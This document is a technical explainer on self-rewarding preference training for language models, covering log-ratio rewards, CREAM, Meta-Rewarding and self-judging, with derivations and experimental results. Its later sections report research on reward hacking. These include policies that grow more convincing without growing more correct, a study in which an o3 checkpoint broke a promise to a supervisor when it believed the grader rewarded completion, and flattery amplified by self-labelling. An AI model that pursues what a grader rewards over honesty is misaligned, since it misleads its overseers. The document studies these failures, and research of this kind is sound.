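A wrong label can do more damage in self-labelling than in ordinary training, because it changes the policy that writes and labels the next round's answers. Over several rounds, the log-ratio mostly amplifies what the model learned from earlier preference data. The model's verbal judgement can add knowledge from pretraining, but its mistakes can also make its later verdicts worse.

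### The ideal case for the log-ratio

Suppose a first round of preference training has found the best policy for a reward $r$ under the usual KL penalty. With $\pi_0$ as the reference model, that policy is

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Its log-ratio reward, $\beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, equals $r$ up to a constant for each prompt. The developer now uses this log-ratio as the reward for a second round, with the same $\beta$ and with $\pi_1$ as the new reference model. The best policy becomes

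$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The developer could have reached $\pi_2$ in a single round by training $\pi_0$ on the original reward with half the KL penalty. The second round therefore only sharpens the preferences that the first round created, without adding information about which answers are good.

If two answers have equal probability under $\pi_0$ and the better one leads by 0.4 in $r/\beta$, its share of their combined probability rises to 60%, 69% and 77% over three rounds. If the first round mistakenly gives that lead to the worse answer, the error grows just as fast, and the better answer's share falls to 40%, 31% and 23%.

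The choice of reference model changes the speed. If the developer scores every round against $\pi_0$ but measures the KL penalty from the latest policy, the log-ratio adds up all earlier rounds and doubles each time. The probability of the better answer then rises to 60%, 69% and 83%. If the KL penalty is also measured from $\pi_0$, the best policy for $\pi_1$'s log-ratio is $\pi_1$ itself, so the second round changes nothing.

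In practice, developers usually keep only which answer scored higher, so a lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 3. The DPO loss on that pair keeps falling however far apart the two log-ratios move. Small accidental preferences can therefore grow faster than in the ideal case.

### Where new information could come from

The derivation assumes that $\pi_1$ is already the best policy on every prompt. A real policy has learned from a limited set of pairs, so another round can extend the learned preference to new prompts and answers. Suppose the original pairs taught a model to admit uncertainty on medical questions. If its log-ratio is also higher for legal answers that admit uncertainty, a round on legal prompts can strengthen that behaviour. Any gain beyond sharpening depends on the preference generalising correctly, and the log-ratio's errors on reworded answers show that this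 can fail.

Sharpening can also help on its own if the first round used too large a $\beta$, so a developer should compare self-labelled training with more training on the original pairs. In DICE's comparison, training on log-ratio labels for new answers scored about five points higher, but some of that lead probably comes from the length penalty, a correction that isn't part of the log-ratio.

### Five rounds of log-ratio labels

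The longest published run comes from CREAM, whose ordinary self-rewarding baseline also uses log-ratio labels. Wang and colleagues continued their Llama 3 experiment for three more rounds after the two described earlier. The table shows average accuracy on their five test sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions:

| Labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
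|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| Log-ratio, softened by consistency (CREAM) | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

Without softening, the model ended almost 12 points below its starting accuracy. On the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 78% to 59%. None of the methods ranked more than about 70% of the test pairs correctly, so many of the preferences that training amplified were probably wrong.

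Softened labels help because they set a limit. With consistency rate $C$ and a difference $d$ between the two log-ratio rewards, CREAM's loss on a pair is

$$-C \log \sigma(d) - (1-C)\log \sigma(-d)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = C$. At the 73% consistency that CREAM measured after one round, training pushes the difference $d$ toward about 1.0. At the 92% measured after two rounds, the target is 2.4. A hard label sets no finite target. A consistency rate below 50% would make training favour the reversed label.

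Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling and training converges, because no step raises the loss. Labelling by the log-ratio always picks the label with the lower loss under the current policy, whether or not that label is correct, so the proof shows that the process is stable but doesn't show that its results are good.

Outside labels helped the weaker model, Llama 2, much more than CREAM's softening did. With labels from a separate reward model and the known answers to the training questions, Llama 2 rose from 49.4% to 59.4% in two rounds, while CREAM raised it to only 50.5%. On Llama 3, CREAM reached 83.4%, slightly better than the 82.1% from outside labels.

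### What a judge can add

A judge can use knowledge that preference training didn't affect. A model may have learned in pretraining that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still sometimes answer "Sydney". If preference training didn't change the probability of either answer, their log-ratios are equal and give no useful label. A judge that checks facts can reject "Sydney", and DPO can then make the model give that answer less often.

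Yuan and colleagues tested this loop with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 example answers and their 1,630 judging examples. In each self-rewarding round, the model answered new prompts, scored its own answers and trained with DPO on the resulting pairs, 3,964 in the first round and 6,942 in the second. The judge's accuracy in the table is its agreement with human rankings of human-written answers:

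| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Judge's accuracy | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |
| After three rounds | 23.0% | | |

The judge improved even though the self-rewarding rounds contained no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions for judging. The judging examples in the first stage made a bigger difference, since a model fine-tuned without them reached only 65.1%.

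These win rates don't correct for length, and the answers more than doubled in length, so part of the gain may come from GPT-4's bias toward long answers. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind test on 50 instructions, so that bias can't explain the whole gain.

The win rate did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. This fits the capital-city example, where the model knows the fact and only needs to use it more reliably. Training on its own judgements can't teach a model a proof technique it never learned.

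### Training the judge as well

In the original loop, DPO trains the model only on pairs of answers, and its judging changes as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the judging. The model scores each answer 11 times. Then, as a "meta-judge", it compares pairs of its own written judgements and picks the more accurate one in each pair. DPO trains the model on these pairs of judgements as well as the pairs of answers.

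The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 22.9%. Fine-tuning on judging examples raised this to 25.5%. Both runs below then had four self-rewarding rounds. Both corrected for length by choosing the shortest high-scoring answer and rejecting the longest low-scoring one.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers trained, judge not trained | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
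| Judge also trained in rounds 1 and 2 | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Judge training added about four points by the end, but better judging may not fully explain the gain. When each model picked its best and worst answers out of seven, GPT-4's ranking matched the model's 64.4% of the time without judge training and 64.5% with it after four rounds. On 170 pairs of randomly sampled answers, the rankings matched 53.0% of the time without judge training and 57.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

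Those low figures also show that a weak judge can produce a useful training signal, at least while its errors are mostly random. Picking the extremes of seven answers helps too, because those pairs are easier to judge than randomly sampled ones.

### Why the gains stop

The meta-judge developed a bias towards judgements that gave higher scores, preferring them 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Most answers then scored near the top of the scale, so the scores could no longer separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge's position bias also grew, and the researchers stopped training the judge after the second round.

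Gains would also stop with a judge that never changes. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are correct, 20% are wrong but convincing, and 40% are obviously wrong. The judge accepts the first two groups and rejects the third. If training removes everything the judge rejects, the share of correct answers rises from 40% to 67%. The judge now accepts every answer, so it can't improve the policy further, although a third of the answers are wrong.

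Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on GSM8K against their own verdicts, with no reference answers and with the models' reasoning suppressed. The share of answers they judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

In this experiment, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt asked it to recompute the solution. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the candidate answer. This fix suits problems with one definite answer, but it is harder to apply to an essay, where the judge's own version would be only one of many good ones.

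### How accurate the judge has to be

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how accurately a model must judge its own answers for the loop to work. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts and used GPT-5 as the outside standard for both the model's answers and its verdicts. The model's verdicts on its own answers initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. To create less accurate judges from the same model, the team flipped some of the labels that agreed with GPT-5.

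| Agreement with GPT-5 at the start | Change in share of good answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no labels flipped) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| About 76% | −6.1 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

A judge that was right 72% of the time did little damage in a single round, but repeating the loop did much more. Zhu and colleagues compared the normal loop with a control in which they froze the judge after the same first update. From a starting agreement of 72.1%, the loop lost another 12.8 points over the next two rounds, while the control lost 0.1. The first update must therefore have caused a loss of only about half a point. From a starting agreement of 17.0%, the loop lost a further 48.8 points and the control lost 6.0.

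The explanation is that answering and judging use the same weights. Let $g$ be the gradient from training on the answers, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $L_{\text{judge}}$ a loss that is low when the model judges well. For a small update,

$$L_{\text{judge}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{judge}}(\theta) - \eta\, \big\langle \nabla L_{\text{judge}}(\theta),\, g \big\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the inner product is positive and training on answers also improves the judge. This could explain the rising judge accuracy in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Wrong labels can turn the inner product negative, and then the same training makes the judge worse. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a single update, but not that it must lead to collapse over many rounds.

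One model, Llama-3.2-3B, collapsed even without artificially flipped labels. It began with 71.8% agreement, and its share of good answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three ordinary rounds. When the team reduced the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 test questions, the share ended at 84.4%. On three stronger models, the same method lowered the share by at most 0.3 points. Deliberately altered training prompts could also cause collapse, both in ordinary self-rewarding training and in CREAM.

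The threshold of roughly 80% applies to this model and task and differs for others. Unlike random flips, a real judge's errors tend to recur on the same kinds of answers, so a real judge with 80% agreement could do more or less harm than random flips at the same rate.

### A guarantee for likelihood rewards

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for repeated self-training. The reward is the model's raw log-probability, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, so the result does not cover the log-ratio or self-judgement.

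In the worked example from the background section, one round of training raised a good answer from a tenth as likely as a mediocre one to about three quarters as likely. A second round on the log-ratio multiplies those odds by 7.4 again, which makes the good answer 5.5 times as likely as the mediocre one. Raw log-probability is higher for whichever answer is already more likely, so a second round on it, with the same $\beta$ of 0.5, cubes the odds and the good answer falls to 0.4 times as likely.

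Let $y_t^*$ be the answer to which the model gives the highest probability after $t$ rounds. The theorem bounds how often the final model gives its top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

$$P\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{F + S_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}$$

The numerator has a fixed part, $F$, and a part that depends on the starting model, $S_T$:

$$F = c^{-1/2}, \qquad S_T = \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\,\kappa_0^{1/2}$$

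Here $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ the number of pairs per round. The starting model's uncertainty, $\kappa_0$, is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of its top answer. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The proof needs three main assumptions:

- The model must be able to represent the best policy for the training objective.
- The probability of the top answer must stay at or above some $c > 0$ on every prompt and in every round.
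- The top answer must always lead the runner-up by at least $\gamma > 0$ in log-probability.

$S_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor starting model. However, their definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and $S_T$ cannot exceed $F$. A poor starting model still weakens the guarantee through $c$, no matter how many rounds follow.

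The bound is also very loose for long answers. If the top answer has 150 tokens, each with probability 0.5, $F$ is at least $2^{75}$, and no realistic number of pairs would make the bound useful. Most importantly, the theorem is about confidence, so a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer also satisfies it.

### Rewards for agreeing with the majority

Another way to train without labels is to sample many answers to a problem and reward those that match the most common one. This consensus reward uses neither a reference model nor a verbal verdict, but it raises a similar difficulty. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse this reward for one problem with $n$ possible answers. In their simplest version, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term with weight $c$ (unrelated to the $c$ above) pulls the policy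 towards giving all answers equal probability.

Let $n$ be the number of possible answers. If $c$ is below $1/n$, almost every starting policy ends up concentrated on the answer that was most likely at the start. If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, the policy always ends up spread evenly across the answers. Between these limits, which are 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

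If a policy initially gives a wrong answer 45% probability and the right one 35%, weak exploration lets the wrong answer take over. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves their order, so strengthening it can keep the right answer available but can't make it the most likely. In their test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a bonus for rare answers increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 samples but lowered the accuracy of single answers. The extra variety helps only if an outside check can find the correct answer.

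### Fixed judges of different sizes

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that are separate from the policy and stay fixed during training. Their results therefore cover verbal judgement, but not self-judgement or the log-ratio reward. For a creative writing task, they trained a 32B evaluator on Reddit votes for stories. They used it to label the training data for smaller Qwen3 judges and to rate the policies trained with those judges on an Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into points.

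Some of the judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others gave it directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two thirds of head-to-head comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

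The mismatch also appeared within a single training run, where a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Test accuracy on human stories can't fully predict how a judge will handle the stories that a policy learns to write for it.

Increasing the judge's size helped even after the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4B policy, the peak rating was 1,488 for a direct judge of the same size, 1,549 for an 8B judge and 1,719 for a 14B judge. A self-judging policy can't benefit from this, because its judge is always its own size.

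There are some reasons to doubt the ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of the policy began with the same line. A different large model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies with the two kinds of judge and preferred the direct-judge policy's story in 42, which is no clear advantage. The 32B evaluator is also a direct judge from the Qwen3 family, so it may have similar preferences to the direct judges it trained.

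### Consequences for alignment

The log-ratio carries the flaws of the original preference data into every later round. Suppose the annotators tended to prefer flattery, and DPO gave a flattering answer a lead of 0.4 in $r/\beta$ over an honest one that had been equally likely before training. In the ideal case, the flattering answer's share of their combined probability grows from 60% to 77% by the third round, without any further human approval of flattery. A developer can correct a judge by adding a rule to its prompt, but correcting the log-ratio requires better data or an explicit adjustment to the score, such as DICE's length penalty.

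A developer can add a principle that was missing from the old data, such as "do not reward flattery", to the judge's rubric and use the new labels the same day. Yuan and colleagues' judging prompt had no explicit safety criteria. They suggest adding some, and they hope that a model could catch harder safety problems in later rounds as its judging improves. The results from Zhu and colleagues show a risk that judging gets worse instead. If training makes the policy more flattering, the judge may also become more tolerant of flattery because it shares the policy's weights, even though the written rule hasn't changed. A judge's leniency towards its own mistakes adds to that risk.

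Training can also teach a model to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The team then gave both copies a task that required breaking a promise to a supervisor.

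| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. The average trend across 14 coding tests was similar, though individual tests varied. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

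Højmark and colleagues point out that training against bad behaviour may teach such a model only what graders reward in that situation, leaving its wider behaviour unchanged. They add that the model may also score well on alignment tests because it treats them as another grader to satisfy. These concerns also apply to self-labelling, although their experiments did not involve it. When a policy judges its own answers, the same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts, so training may find the judge's weaknesses especially easily.

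These results are a good reason to use a fixed judge, such as a saved copy of the starting model. It stops errors in the new answers from changing how answers are judged, and in the safety experiment this prevented nearly all of the later harm. But a fixed judge keeps its original errors, and the policy can start producing answers on which those errors are more common. In PRIME, a fixed log-ratio scorer became less accurate as the policy changed. In the creative-writing study, policies trained with fixed judges lost an average of 60 to 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training.

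Fresh human labels can correct the labelling standard itself. They are most useful on the policy's latest answers, where old labels are least informative about quality. When the budget is limited, it makes sense to label pairs on which the log-ratio and the judge disagree, plus some random pairs to catch errors common to both.

An outside audit should use labels that never enter training. Zhou's check against known answers found a 74-point gap between the pass rate and true accuracy, which no one could have detected from the judge's own scores. For open-ended tasks, a developer can have people label a new random sample of the policy's answers after each round and compare those labels with the model's verdicts. A sample of 400 answers has a margin of error of about four points, which is enough to distinguish 85% agreement from 72%, but not reliably from 81%. The safety experiment had already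 lost most of its gain at 81% agreement, so a developer who wants to stop before the decline needs a larger sample or has to stop at the first sign of falling agreement.
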